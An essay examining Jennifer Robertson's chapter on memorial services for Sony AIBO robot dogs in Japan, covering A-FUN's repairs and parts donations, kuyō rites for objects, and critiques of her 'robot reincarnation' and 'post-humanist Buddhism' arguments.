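# Jennifer Robertson on robot funerals and robot reincarnation in Japan

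## AIBO robot dogs and the memorial services held for them

Since January 2015, Buddhist priests in Japan have performed memorial services for AIBO, a dog-like home robot that Sony sold from 1999 to 2006. Owners give up robots that no longer work, a priest chants sutras over them, and technicians then take them apart and use the parts to repair other AIBOs. The press usually calls the services robot funerals.

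Jennifer Robertson is an anthropologist of Japan who wrote *Robo sapiens japanicus* (2018), a book on robots, gender and the family there. In November 2014, two months before the first AIBO service, she gave a talk in Leiden on what happens to robots that stop working. She developed the talk into the chapter "Robot Reincarnation: Rubbish, Artefacts, and Mortuary Rituals" (2018). She consulted the chapter's web sources in July 2015, so most of the services, and other anthropologists' fieldwork at them, came too late for her to use.

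### The robot and its owners

The name AIBO is short for "Artificial Intelligence RoBOt" and puns on *aibō*, the Japanese word for a companion or partner. Sony's Computer Science Laboratory developed the robot in the 1990s, and it went on sale in June 1999 for 250,000 yen, a little over 2,000 dollars. According to Mohri and Norimatsu (2025), in *AIBOにみる「修理の心得」* (roughly, "What AIBO teaches about repair"), customers in Japan bought the first 3,000 units in twenty minutes, and Americans bought another 2,000 in four days. Sony had expected its customers to be men in their thirties who liked gadgets. White and Katsuno (2021) point out in *Toward an Affective Sense of Life*, an anthropological study of the memorial services, that women in their fifties and older bought it too. Sony sold about 150,000 over seven years.

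AIBO had a camera, a microphone and other sensors, and between 15 and 20 moving parts depending on the model. It could walk, sit, stretch, kick a ball and wag its tail, and it was programmed to express six emotions. The engineers based these on the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that people everywhere recognise a few basic emotions in the face. They also gave AIBO a capacity to learn, which developed through four stages: childhood, youth, adolescence and adulthood. Each robot's behaviour was shaped by its experiences at home and how its owner treated it, so two AIBOs from the same production line would end up acting differently.

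White and Katsuno describe how AIBO's designers, who were not aiming for obedience, rewrote two of science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. They kept the ban on harming people, replaced the duty to obey with a duty to "attend to and love its owners", and added that a robot which has to listen to its owner's rambling may sometimes answer with something nasty. Norimatsu Nobuyuki, a former Sony employee who has repaired AIBOs for more than a decade, thinks people grew so fond of the robots because they did not simply obey. He told Satō (2017), in *Remembering AIBO*, that the robot ignores orders at first and over the years comes to do what its owner expects, much as a child might. An owner cannot replace a robot that has changed in this way by buying another one.

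Sony's software took AIBO through four life stages, ending at adulthood. The engineers had considered programming AIBO to die but decided this would be a bad idea in an entertainment robot. White and Katsuno write that the owners themselves added death as a fifth stage when the robots' bodies began to wear out.

Sony stopped making the AIBO in 2006, when the company was in financial trouble, but it kept an "AIBO Clinic" open for repairs until March 2014, by which time spare parts had run out. Hideko Mori, a 70-year-old owner in Tokyo, told Agence France-Presse that she had "never thought there was a limit to his life" (Suzuki, 2015, *In Japan, robot dogs are for life*). Her robot stopped moving in May 2014, two months after the clinic closed. She emailed a former Sony worker in the dog's voice, asking whether it had to die because it could not walk. He referred her to a repair firm called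 A-FUN, which had the robot working again in two months.

### A-FUN and its organ donors

Norimatsu had founded A-FUN in Chiba Prefecture, east of Tokyo, to repair products that Sony no longer serviced, and he staffed it with retired Sony technicians. None had worked on AIBO when the first owner asked for help. They had no parts or design plans, and the first repair took four months. Other owners heard about it, and by early 2015 more than 180 robots were on the waiting list. About two years later, Satō put the number repaired at 400.

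A-FUN set up its AIBO department as a hospital and called it Aibo Dock, writing "aibo" with the characters for love and longing. (Sony's own aibo Dock is a separate service for a newer model, which TMTPost's *索尼宣布在日本停售人工智能机器狗aibo ERS-1000* lists among the company's continuing support.) Staff speak of "surgery" and "treatment", and say that a repaired robot is "discharged". Hiroshi Funabashi, who supervises the work, told Suzuki that owners report their robots' "aching joints" and see him as more of a doctor than an engineer.

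Some of this may be salesmanship, but Norimatsu also describes a case in which A-FUN's technicians did not take the idea seriously enough. After finishing work on one robot's body, they noticed a scratch on its face and fitted a new face panel as a courtesy. The owner called to say that this was not their dog, and A-FUN put the old face back at once. Norimatsu concluded that the scratch was part of the owner's history with the robot, and that the technically perfect repair was not what the customer wanted.

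A-FUN had constant difficulty getting parts, which were no longer manufactured and could only come from other AIBOs. The company bought old units at internet auctions until owners learned of the shortage and began to send in robots that were beyond repair. It calls such a donation *kentai*, the word for leaving one's body to medical science, and in English its staff talk of organ donors. Many of the robots came with letters giving the dog's name and describing its life. *Fido funeral* (Suzuki, 2018) quotes a letter from one owner who had cried when deciding to say goodbye and wrote, "Please help other AIBOs".

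The technicians were reluctant to take a screwdriver to machines that had arrived in this way. Norimatsu told Satō that they first wanted to pay their respects and pray for the repose of the robots' souls. Japan already had a rite for this, *kuyō*, a usually Buddhist memorial that people hold for the dead and also for animals and objects they have used. The best-known rite for objects is *hari kuyō*, for worn-out sewing needles, which dates back at least to the Edo period (from 1603) and mixes Buddhist with other folk and religious practices. People also hold *kuyō* for dolls, and the temple Banshō-ji held one for computers in 2002. According to Satō, the ceremony lets the object's soul depart so that the owner can dispose of the object without lingering attachment.

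A-FUN took its proposal to Ōi Bungen, head priest of Kōfuku-ji, a temple about 450 years old in Isumi, Chiba. Accounts of how they met differ slightly. White and Katsuno write that Norimatsu heard an "interesting Buddhist monk" on local radio, while Satō credits an A-FUN engineer who lived near the temple. Ōi, who had been a radio hobbyist in his youth, gladly agreed.

### A service at Kōfuku-ji, April 2018

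Daniel White, the 2021 study's first author, attended the sixth service, in April 2018. The robots stood side by side on a long, three-tiered altar covered in white linen, facing the priest and about fifty people. Suzuki reports that each robot wore a tag showing where it had come from and which family it had belonged to, though White does not mention the tags.

Ōi began by chanting rapidly from the Lotus Sutra, the scripture his Nichiren school of Buddhism reveres most, to comfort the robots' spirits. He then walked along the row waving a string of prayer beads to free the spirits from their mechanical bodies. Next he sat down and read the *ekōmon*, a prayer that passes the service's merit on to the dead. Priests of his school usually take its words from the Lotus Sutra, but Ōi had written his own. He then thanked the guests and talked informally about what robot companions can teach people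 about life and about Buddha-nature, the potential for attaining Buddhahood, which some Japanese Buddhist teachings extend to plants and objects. Palro, a small humanoid robot that Fujisoft makes for conversation with elderly people, recited the closing sutra, assisted by two dog-like robots with high mechanical voices.

Then A-FUN's employees packed the robots into boxes and sent them to the service centre for parts.

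Ōi at first decorated the altar with flowers and fruit, as for any Buddhist service, but later switched to pliers, wire clippers and circuit testers, which he thought the robots might find more fitting. Robot chanting began at the fourth service, when A-FUN's engineers surprised him with an AIBO they had programmed to recite sutras.

The funeral seems always to have come before the dismantling. Suzuki reported in 2015 that robots became donors only once people had paid their respects, and in 2018 Norimatsu told Suzuki, "We don't take parts before we hold a funeral for them". Norimatsu said he wants to "return the souls to the owners" and so make the robot a machine whose parts his staff can use. He gave the same purpose in 2025. Ōi describes the funeral as a moment when the souls can pass from the robots' bodies, but does not say that they go to the owners. On either account, the funeral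 changes the robot from somebody's dog into a source of spare parts, so dismantling it beforehand would defeat the purpose.

Only the company's word supports the claim that A-FUN keeps strictly to this rule, apart from White's observation that the packing followed the prayers. The company also benefits from the services, because it cannot repair AIBOs without donated ones and a ceremony makes it easier for owners to part with their robots. Norimatsu says that the services have helped his business. The temple receives donations from owners and from A-FUN, as is customary for Buddhist rites in Japan. Norimatsu and Ōi both firmly deny that money is the motive, and Ōi has scolded researchers for misunderstanding *kuyō* on this point. The services can comfort owners and also keep A-FUN supplied.

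Few owners attend the services. At the one White attended, A-FUN's employees outnumbered them. Burch (2018), in *In Japan, a Buddhist Funeral Service for Robot Dogs*, reports that the ceremonies are closed to the public and that the staff stand in for the robots' families. Most owners therefore take part by post, sending the robot, perhaps with a letter, and relying on the priest and the technicians for the rest. One owner wrote, "I feel relieved to know there will be a prayer for my AIBO".

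### From 2015 to the present

The date of the first service determines whether Robertson could have known of one when she spoke in Leiden. Norimatsu, writing in 2025, dates it to January 2014. Mohri, introducing the same article, gives 2015, and Suzuki's report of 25 February 2015 refers to the service "last month", so it took place in January 2015. Norimatsu's date would also put the first funeral at a time when Sony's clinic was still open. Suzuki reports 19 robots at the first service. Satō gives 17, as does Burch, who relied on Satō's article for much of the history.

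The counts for the sixth service, on 26 April 2018, also differ, with White and Katsuno reporting 109 robots and Suzuki 114. Neither gap matters much, but the running totals are more puzzling. Suzuki and Burch report that A-FUN had held services for about 800 AIBOs by April 2018. Hamada and Gu (2026) count nearly 900 robots across thirteen services at Kōfuku-ji between January 2015 and November 2024, in *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*, a paper on avatars for voice assistants that cites the organiser's own notices. If both totals are right, the seven services after April 2018 included roughly a hundred robots in all, about as many as the sixth service alone. White and Katsuno had understood that the temple held a ceremony whenever around a hundred robots had accumulated. Either that practice changed as the supply of old AIBOs dwindled, or one of the totals is wrong.

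For the fourteenth service, on 11 December 2025, Aibo Dock moved to another temple, Unmonji in Matsuyama, on the island of Shikoku, far to the west of Isumi. Hamada and Gu give no reason for the move, and their record, compiled in the autumn of 2026, ends with this service.

Sony returned to the business in January 2018 with a new model, spelled "aibo" in lower case, which connects to the company's servers. It did not resume repairs of the old models. Norimatsu believes that the memorial services and the publicity around them helped bring about the relaunch. White and Katsuno accept this but offer only his own account as evidence.

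Sony announced in June 2026 that it would stop selling the new model, aibo, in Japan once stocks ran out, but would continue to supply parts and repairs, according to The Straits Times' *Sony to end sales of robot pet dog Aibo in Japan* (2026). ABC News' *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship* (2026) reports that by late November the robot had sold out and was no longer in production. Owners who have to part with one can donate it to an "adoption program", in which Sony repairs and upgrades the robot and places it in a hospital or another facility. A-FUN has long done something similar with donated AIBOs that are still in good order. It finds them new owners, who must promise not to resell them, or places them in children's hospitals and homes for the elderly. Norimatsu calls the robot's life after rehoming a new *kensei*, or dog's life, a play on the Japanese word for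 a human life.

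## Why discarded robots receive memorial services, according to Robertson

### Things thrown away and things taken away

An owner who sends a broken AIBO to A-FUN has decided not to treat it as rubbish. Robertson's "Robot Reincarnation" (2018) begins by discussing what people mean by rubbish. She calls it "a human invention", a category for things that people no longer find useful. An object can leave the category if somebody recycles it, makes art from it or puts it in a museum.

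Several of Robertson's examples come from the aftermath of the tsunami that struck north-eastern Japan in March 2011. Curators at the Rias Ark Museum in Kesennuma gathered household objects from the wreckage for a permanent exhibition, as a memorial to the people who had used them. In Ishinomaki, children made art out of salvaged toys, tools and utensils, and two of their pieces were robots. The catalogue of the children's work distinguishes between things people discard because they no longer need them and things that still matter to them but that the sea took. Robertson makes the same distinction about the museum's collection, whose objects the tsunami had "violently wrested" from their owners.

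Robertson does not apply the distinction to AIBO, but it fits well. Owners still wanted their robots when Sony's spare parts ran out. A robot that no longer works may be useless, but its owner has still lost something, and putting the robot out with the rubbish does not address that loss.

The robots sent into the damaged nuclear reactors at Fukushima after the tsunami are a harder case because they had no owners in this sense. High radiation disabled them, and their operators abandoned them. In January 2013 a Japanese blogger proposed building a tomb where people could hold *kuyō* for the robots that had not come back, reasoning that Japan already had tombs and memorial services for needles, so robots might as well have them too. This is a single blog post, and Robertson does not report that anybody built the tomb, but it shows how easily someone who knew the needle rites could extend them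 to robots, two years before the first AIBO service.

The post reminded Robertson of Scooby Doo, a small tank-like robot that American soldiers used to defuse bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. A bomb it was working on exploded and damaged it beyond repair, and the soldiers felt bereaved. Its remains are now in a museum in Bedford, Massachusetts, next to a plaque. According to the *Daily Mail* report she cites, soldiers often name their robots, promote them to staff sergeant and award them Purple Hearts (the American medal for the wounded), and sometimes hold funerals for them. Robertson asks whether Scooby Doo is an anomaly but does not answer. If the report is right, people can want a funeral for a robot without any background in Japanese religion, and her explanation must allow for that.

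### The religious explanation

People in Japan held memorial services for many kinds of objects before they held them for robots. Robertson mentions services for tea whisks, clocks, chopsticks, spectacles, calligraphy brushes and brassieres, and a 1985 newspaper cartoon that made fun of the custom by showing a service for lost golf balls. Since the 1990s, more owners have also given their pets Buddhist rites, and some families now share a grave with their pets. Shinto priests had already consecrated Japan's first industrial robots as new workers when factories installed them in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

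The range of objects given memorial services has kept growing. The Japan Times (2020) reported a service at a Tokyo temple for about fifty company seals, which three firms had given up as they moved to remote work and digital paperwork. The newspaper explained the custom by listing needles, scissors, dolls and Aibo as examples.

Robertson explains these services by arguing that Japanese religious traditions lack "any ontological pressure to make distinctions" between the organic and the inorganic, the animate and the inanimate, or the human and the non-human. In other words, these traditions don't push people to sort things into separate kinds. She describes all these beings and things as linked in one continuous network. Where people feel no need to draw these lines, a robot can receive the same treatment as a needle or a pet, even if nobody believes a robot dog is alive. Someone who draws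 the lines sharply will think the funeral rests on a mistake about what a robot is.

Robertson finds support for this in both of Japan's main religions. In Shinto, as she describes it, *kami*, the deities or vital forces, are present in manufactured things as well as natural ones, so a robot can have them as a tree or a mountain can. For Buddhism, she first cites Masahiro Mori, a robotics engineer who wrote *The Buddha in the Robot*. Mori held that robots have "the potential for attaining Buddhahood", and that engineers who recognise the same Buddha-nature in themselves and in their robots will be able to design good machines for proper purposes.

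Her other authority is Fabio Rambelli, a scholar of Japanese religion whose *Buddhist Materiality* (2007) is a history of how Japanese Buddhists have thought about objects. Rambelli shows that they could use objects to give shape to their deepest religious ideas, and did not see the material world only as a distraction from salvation. Robertson concludes that a *kuyō* gives people a powerful way to express their closeness to familiar things that no longer work but that they cannot simply throw away.

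Robertson also explains why machines needed a new kind of service. Priests often burn the objects after a *kuyō* to purify the spirit inside and set it free. Computers and robots contain salvageable metals, such as gold and copper, and other materials that give off poisonous gases when burned, so a temple that wants to hold a rite for them must dispose of them another way.

Kretschmer (2000), in *Mortuary Rites for Inanimate Objects*, had already criticized the Buddhist part of the explanation. She found two problems with attributing the rites to the doctrine that plants and objects can attain enlightenment. Japanese Buddhists were discussing the doctrine many centuries before the Edo period, but there is no proof that anyone held such rites before then. And people who attend the rites today do not give the doctrine as their reason. She cited Mori's book as evidence that some intellectuals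 are familiar with the idea.

Kretschmer had watched needle services at three Tokyo temples in 1996 and 1998. At Sensō-ji, the best known of them, visitors pushed their needles into a large block of tofu so that, after a lifetime of hard work, the needles could pierce something soft. A priest told her that the temple would later bury the needles, and insisted, using the English words, that this was "reincarnation" and not "recycling". The visitors mostly said they had come to thank their needles, pray for better sewing or ask for safety while they worked.

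She also noticed that plants hardly ever receive *kuyō*, although they are more clearly alive than objects are, and that every object she knew of that did receive one was man-made. She suggested that people respond to what they have put into an object. The painter Tanomura Chikuden (1777–1835), for example, set up a memorial stone for his brushes, which he regarded as an extension of his own body. This explanation fits AIBO at least as well as Mori's does, because owners spent years shaping how their robots behaved.

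None of this refutes Robertson, who also stresses intimacy with the object. A doctrine can make a rite seem reasonable even to people who never mention the doctrine. But her claim that the traditions exert no pressure at all is too sweeping. White and Katsuno point out that Rambelli's own book shows the Japanese disagreeing about the life of objects since the medieval period, and changing their views as politics and the economy changed. Other scholars have also criticised the appeal to Shinto.

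### The computer service at Banshō-ji

Robertson's fullest example is a service for computers at Banshō-ji, a temple founded in the mid-sixteenth century that now stands in Nagoya's electronics district. Its head priest also runs a software company. The temple puts on daily performances by *karakuri*, clockwork dolls from the Edo period that people sometimes call Japan's first robots.

The televised service took place in May 2002. Desktop computers, laptops and printers stood in a row across the main altar, along with vases of flowers marked with the donors' names. In the middle was a single memorial tablet for all the machines, like those Buddhist families keep for dead relatives. Trays of oranges and packaged goods flanked it, and incense burned in front of the altar.

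The rite began at one o'clock and lasted thirty minutes. The priest first read out the names of all the owners, which gave the people parting with the machines a place in the rite. The priest then chanted a sutra. Rambelli has observed that people in Japan today often value sutra chanting simply as something uplifting to be thankful for, and Robertson thinks that at Banshō-ji it helped create a Buddhist atmosphere.

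Afterwards the temple's staff took the computers to a recycling centre, which separated them into parts. Nagoya had introduced strict recycling rules two years before. The city collected electronic devices only once a month, and anyone discarding a computer first had to notify city hall and obtain a certificate of permission. Many residents found this inconvenient. For 1,000 yen, about nine euros, Banshō-ji held the service, obtained the permits and handled the recycling.

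Robertson presents the Banshō-ji service as a much earlier precedent for the AIBO funerals, which she says were not the first memorial service for robots. But the machines on the altar were computers and printers, and she does not report that anyone had named them or thought of them as family. The service was also not the first such rite for electronic equipment. Kretschmer's list of objects that received *kuyō* already included semiconductors in 2000. Associated Press' *Japan Temple Holds Funeral Service* (2001) reported that monks at Sensō-ji chanted sutras over a pachinko (Japanese pinball) machine in August 2001. The manufacturer, Heiwa, had arranged the ceremony to say farewell to an estimated 500,000 of its machines. Banshō-ji is a better precedent for what happens after an AIBO service, when the machine is sent to be taken apart.

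Robertson contrasts memorial services with the recycling of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from the American company iRobot. She quotes instructions from the website of ProTech Robotics, which sells Roomba parts. They begin "We all love our roombas", then list the pounds of plastic and feet of wiring in each machine, warn that some batteries contain toxic cadmium, and invite customers to mail in their old robots for recycling. Robertson calls this method "distinctly non-religious" and "non-aestheticized".

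The comparison is unfair, though, because a parts supplier's web page will not contain a ritual in any country. The proper Japanese counterpart is ordinary advice on getting rid of a computer, such as Fukuoka City's *Personal Computers*. Residents must ask the maker to collect the machine, and pay between 3,000 and 7,000 yen if it does not carry a recycling mark. These instructions are as dry as ProTech's. Kretschmer noted that most recycling in Japan happens without any *kuyō*.

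Robertson's own material contains a better comparison. The American company iRobot made both the vacuum cleaner that owners send off for recycling and Scooby Doo, a PackBot that soldiers mourned and that ended up in a museum with a plaque. The soldiers had worked beside Scooby Doo in danger, which seems to matter more here than nationality. A vacuum cleaner is also a poor match for AIBO, which Sony designed as a companion.

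Japan has an established rite that temples can offer to anyone parting with an object, while the United States mostly lacks one. The rite can spread beyond Japan, though. Treeleaf, an English-language Zen community, has held its own service for computers, phones, wires and apps, which its founder, Jundo, describes in *You are Invited to our DENKI KUYO Memorial Service for Electronics ... Friday* as based on a traditional Japanese rite.

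### Temples as a service industry

Robertson concludes from Banshō-ji and the first AIBO service that religious organisations are "in part, a service industry". They adapt to what people want, which may be spiritual comfort, a tangible benefit or both. Computer owners could pay their respects and get rid of awkward waste. The temples gained income, publicity, a more modern reputation and new clients. Robertson expected the AIBO service to bring Kōfuku-ji "much-needed revenue", though she gives no figures for the temple's finances.

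Ōi and Norimatsu deny that money is their motive, but temples can still be providing a service, since a priest can meet a demand and receive donations for it without doing it for the money. One would also expect a priest to deny being motivated by money. Taipei Times (2017) explains that families traditionally decide how much to give, and that monks are not supposed to expect a reward. Critics accuse temples of caring more about revenue than about spiritual guidance, and an official of the Japan Buddhist Federation admitted that some monks had improperly demanded particular sums. A sincere priest would resent being suspected of greed as much as a guilty one would, so Ōi's irritation with researchers is weak evidence either way. Banshō-ji's fixed fee of 1,000 yen looks more commercial, but it also paid for the permits and the recycling.

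White and Katsuno cite the ethnographer Matsuzaki Kenzō and Kretschmer as linking the late twentieth-century growth of these rites to temples' search for new income as their older sources declined. Kretschmer's article on needle rites, at least, does not support this. It does not discuss the temples' income, and it gives most of the credit for the modern needle services to trade associations. An association of sewing teachers has helped run the one at Sensō-ji since 1935. Kretschmer thinks such groups want to express gratitude and pray for business, but also to get publicity and strengthen the ties among their members. In that case, the people who bring the objects have the commercial interest, as with Heiwa's pachinko machines. A-FUN fits this pattern closely, since it proposed the AIBO services to the temple and needed the parts.

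Separate evidence indicates that many temples are under financial pressure. Most of Japan's 70,000 to 75,000 parish temples get most of their income from funerals and rites for ancestors, according to Graf (2021), in *Japanese Temple Buddhism during COVID-19*. Duteil-Ogata (2015), in *New Funeral Practices in Japan*, found that cheaper alternatives had been simplifying or replacing traditional Buddhist funeral practices since the 1990s. Families are also moving more graves. Nawa, Imaoka and colleagues, in *寺院運営アップデート* (roughly, "Updating temple management"), cite government figures of 166,889 relocations in 2023, more than twice the number in 2010.

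According to Graf, Banshō-ji differs from these parish temples because it is independent and has relied for centuries on visitors who want protection, success or good fortune. It now has a digital screen over the entrance and indoor graves with facial recognition, and its sales of wooden prayer plaques rose by 30 to 40 per cent during the pandemic. These observations date from almost twenty years after the computer service, so they cannot establish what the priest had in mind in 2002. They do show that Banshō-ji is quick to offer new services, but they make it doubtful that falling income is the reason.

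The practical and religious explanations mostly complement each other because they account for different things. Nagoya's new rules and a priest with a software company help to explain why a computer service took place there in 2002, which a centuries-old attitude to objects cannot explain. But a waste contractor could have handled the permits, so convenience does not explain why residents would go to a temple, or why the temple put up a memorial tablet and read out their names. Explaining that requires the custom of *kuyō*, which, according to Allegra Lab's *Heritage out of Control*, both shows respect for objects and removes waste from people's lives.

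Something similar happened with dolls. Kretschmer reports that the Awashima Kada Shrine in Wakayama, which received about 300,000 dolls a year, used to burn them all. But more and more of them were plastic and gave off dioxin, a poison, when they burned. Concerned about the pollution, the shrine decided to keep purifying the plastic dolls but then, if the owners agreed, give them to children's charities instead of burning them.

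The two explanations could still conflict over what a particular owner wanted. Robertson quotes nobody who brought a computer to Banshō-ji, so it is impossible to say how many came for the sutra and how many for the permit. Some owners may not have been sure themselves. Gygi (2018) argues in *Things that Believe* that memorial rites for dolls give people a sense of closure by following the correct form, and that they do not address what anyone believes about dolls. If the same is true of rites for machines, an owner could have come for the permit and still left feeling they had said a proper goodbye.

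## What Robertson means by robot reincarnation

The title of Robertson's chapter refers to afterlives like those of the computers from Banshō-ji and the AIBOs from Kōfuku-ji, which were reused as materials and spare parts. Robertson came up with the phrase "robot reincarnation" while thinking about what happens to defunct robots, especially animal-like and human-like ones with personalities. She doesn't define reincarnation for robots, and in her examples sometimes the whole machine survives, sometimes a few parts, and sometimes only what the machine had learned.

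### Repairing the old body

Robertson starts with Astro Boy, the robot hero of Tezuka Osamu's comics and cartoons. Most Japanese roboticists name him as their inspiration, and all those she interviewed kept a picture or figurine of him at work. In the story, a scientist called Tenma is so absorbed in trying to build a robot with human emotions that he neglects his son, Tobio. The boy runs away and dies in a car accident, and Tenma builds a robot in his likeness. When Tenma realises the robot will never grow up, he turns against it and sells it to a circus. The circus owner eventually throws it into a closet full of discarded robots, where it runs out of power. Another scientist, Ochanomizu, restores it to life and later builds it a family and a dog.

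Robertson treats the rescue as the reincarnation. The same robot wakes up in the same body, with a new mission to protect the world from criminals and other dangers. The robot was also a replacement for Tobio after his death, but in her retelling it has only the boy's looks, and Tenma's rejection of it suggests that he did not feel he had his son back.

Robertson sees a parallel in the humanoids that Aizawa Jirō, a close friend of Tezuka's, built between 1950 and 1955. Aizawa was the first director of an institute meant to make science fun for children, and he made 800 robot toys for that purpose. His humanoids appeared at the Osaka Expo in 1970 and then went into storage. Roboticists at the Kanagawa Institute of Technology got them working again in time for a 2009 robot festival in Toyama, and they have since toured galleries and museums. The restorers used original parts where they could,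 but had trouble finding working vacuum tubes.

Aizawa's robots kept their bodies, apart from some components, but were no longer used to entertain children. Robertson mentions no memories or personality for the restorers to recover. "Repair" would describe this restoration well enough, as it does for the AIBOs that A-FUN gets walking again. Funabashi, the company's repair supervisor, told Suzuki that he does not enhance old AIBOs but tries to restore them to health. Emiko Norimatsu, who runs A-FUN with Nobuyuki Norimatsu, went further in *The Lifecycle of Social Robots*, telling Kamino, Šabanović and Jung, "As long as it is repairable, a robot can live forever." On that view, a repaired robot has not died, so repairing it is not reincarnation.

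### Parts in other bodies, memories in a new one

When A-FUN dismantles an AIBO after its funeral, that robot comes to an end, but some of its parts are reused in other AIBOs. A motor from one robot may get another walking, but the first robot's habits don't transfer with it. The company compares this to organ donation, which seems more apt than reincarnation because few people would say that a kidney donor lives again as the patient. Robertson nonetheless describes the AIBO rite as including "the re-embodiment of robots". In the same part of the chapter, she mentions retired assembly-line robots that people have turned into ornaments. A welding arm can become a lamp holder or a coat rest, but it is then no longer part of a robot.

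Robertson's clearest example is PLEO, a robot dinosaur whose maker itself uses the word "reincarnation". Innvo Labs, a Chinese firm based in Hong Kong and Nevada, modelled PLEO on a week-old Camarasaurus. The version it released in December 2011, PLEO rb (for "reborn"), develops a personality by learning from its owners and other PLEOs as it passes from birth to adolescence. If it has a critical hardware fault after the 90-day warranty runs out, its owner can exchange it for another at a reduced price under the PLEO Reincarnation Program. What the old robot had learned goes into the new one, "effectively transporting the old robo-pet's personality into its body reincarnate", as Robertson puts it.

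In this case, the data carry over to the replacement, but the owner loses the whole original body. This may matter more than it sounds, because no two PLEO rbs look exactly alike. Each has a random combination of eyeballs, eyelids and eye-shadow colours, and skins vary slightly in their shade of green. The replacement would probably look like a different dinosaur. The scheme would probably not satisfy the AIBO owner who noticed a new face panel and said that this was not their dog.

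Robertson also says that PLEO rb represents the "rebirth" of the earlier model. In this further sense of reincarnation, the product line continues, rather than any individual robot. Sony's 2018 aibo would count as AIBO reborn in this sense, but that would do little to console an owner whose own AIBO had stopped working.

Owners disagree about whether moving a robot's memories to a new body would bring it back. Kamino and colleagues interviewed thirteen robot owners in the Tokyo area in 2023. One owned a LOVOT, a soft, warm companion robot made by Groove X, and said that if it burned in a fire he would be grateful to have its memories in a new body. An owner of the newer aibo said she wouldn't know how to process being handed such a robot, and asked whether it was "okay to duplicate life as it flows continuously". Her worry applies to data, which a company could in principle load into two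 robots, but not to souls, which are usually thought to occupy one body at a time.

After the Noto earthquake of January 2024, a LOVOT owner asked Groove X's chief executive whether owner and robot could meet again if the robot's body broke down but "the soul is in the cloud". He answered that the robot's memories would be safe in a backup as long as the robot had been connected to the internet.

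One family in the study did the reverse of what PLEO's makers offer, keeping the robot's body but erasing its memories. A man had taken over an aibo from his mother, who spent her last moments in hospital with it. He looked so much like her that the robot kept mistaking him for her, and it came to look for her every day. He and his wife erased its memories because they found this hard to watch. They still play with it at the hour when his mother used to, but it now has a different birthday, and they speak of it almost as a new animal.

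### Reincarnation and rebirth

Robertson acknowledges that "reincarnation" is an awkward word to use in connection with a Buddhist rite. Many scholars distinguish it from rebirth. In reincarnation, which is central to Hinduism, a person's eternal self or immortal soul moves into another body. The person's karma, the moral effect of their actions in life, determines whether that body is human or animal. Buddhists speak instead of rebirth, in which a person's physical and mental energies continue in different forms after death.

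The difference comes from the Buddhist Law of Impermanence, which teaches that the self is transient. If so, nobody has a permanent soul that could leave one body and enter another. One life can still give rise to the next, as one lamp can light another without any object passing between them.

AIBOs receive a Buddhist service, but by these definitions the reuse of their parts is not strictly reincarnation. It is closer to rebirth, because the robot breaks up and pieces of it continue in other forms, while no single self survives. Even the comparison with rebirth is only partial, since nothing mental continues. PLEO's scheme looks much more like reincarnation, because a personality moves from a broken body to a working one, but Robertson says it has "no explicit connection to religious practices".

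Robertson connects robots to reincarnation through research on people's beliefs by Horie Norichika, a scholar of religion. In her summary, many Japanese who identify as Buddhists have believed since the 1980s that reincarnation lets them keep growing as individuals and fulfil a mission they did not accomplish in one lifetime. They welcome it as another chance, whereas traditional Buddhism regards it as a source of suffering that comes from attachment to the self. Robertson calls their outlook a "new age" Buddhism.

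Horie's evidence may be narrower than this summary implies. Valerio (2015), in *Valerio on Religion and Psychotherapy in Modern Japan*, a review of the book containing Horie's study, describes the study as web-based research on clients of past-life therapy, who try to recall earlier lives to deal with their present problems. These clients are presumably more interested in reincarnation than most Buddhists are, and more inclined to see it as a means of self-improvement.

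However, belief in reincarnation seems to be common in Japan. In *The Understanding Reception of Reincarnation in Contemporary Japan*, Miyai cites a survey by the Japanese Association for the Study of Religion and Society in which more than half of the university students believed, or were likely to believe, in a previous life and reincarnation. This makes Robertson's general picture more plausible, but the students were not necessarily Buddhists, and the survey did not cover robots.

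### A "post-humanist Buddhism"

Robertson ends the chapter by applying Horie's finding to robots. She argues that the AIBO service is a sign that "a post-humanist Buddhism" is emerging. Post-humanist thinkers generally reject a sharp division between humans and everything else. In this form of Buddhism, she writes, people understand reincarnation as extending a lasting self or soul so that it can "complete a yet unrealized mission in this life".

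It is hard to tell whose self Robertson means. If it is the robot's, someone would have to believe that an AIBO has a mission to finish. If it is the owner's, the AIBO service is a strange example, because the owner does not get a new body. Horie's subjects were thinking about their own lives, whereas the machines at Kōfuku-ji were going to be used for spare parts.

Her account of the service cannot settle the question, because it quotes no owner and relies on Suzuki's news report of February 2015, the source of her quotations from the priest and A-FUN's repair supervisor. Ōi spoke of souls passing from the robots' bodies, but not of new bodies. Norimatsu told Suzuki, "I believe owners feel they have souls as long as they are with them". A soul that depends on the owner's company is quite unlike the "non-transient" one in Robertson's conclusion.

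The funeral comes before the dismantling, which also counts against Robertson's interpretation. Ōi and Norimatsu do not seem to think an old AIBO passes its soul on to the next one.

One owner's hope that a donated robot would help other AIBOs comes closest to a mission. The other AIBOs benefit, although the donated robot itself does not continue.

Robertson's use of "post-humanist" is easier to defend if the word means only that Buddhist priests perform rites for things that are not human. But the needle rites are much older than the AIBO service, so on this reading the service extends an old practice and isn't evidence of a new Buddhism.

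Two reviews of her book *Robo sapiens japanicus*, both published under the book's title, made related complaints. Borthwick (2020) wrote that its discussion of religion rests on generalisations about the role of Buddhism and Shinto in Japanese society. Shibe and Tebble admired the book but objected to its broad statements about how "the Japanese" perceive the world. Nineteen robots at one temple are a small basis for a claim about a new Buddhism "among Japanese".

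Robertson herself gave religion a smaller role when White interviewed her about the book. She said that roboticists' spiritual orientations, whether Shinto, Buddhist or monotheist, do not seem to affect how they work together in the laboratory. She did not bring up robot funerals or reincarnation.

### Innovation 25 and shared graves

In her conclusion, Robertson describes a mission that robots "of all stripes" will help with "if Innovation 25 prevails". Innovation 25 was Prime Minister Abe Shinzō's plan, unveiled in February 2007, for how Japan should look by 2025. As Shibe and Tebble summarise it, humanoid robots would belong to families, and robots providing care and companionship would have solved the problems of an ageing population, low birth rates and a shortage of workers. Abe lost office within a year but returned in December 2012. The following June, according to Robertson, he announced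 2.28 billion yen (about 18 million euros) for developing robots to nurse and care for the elderly.

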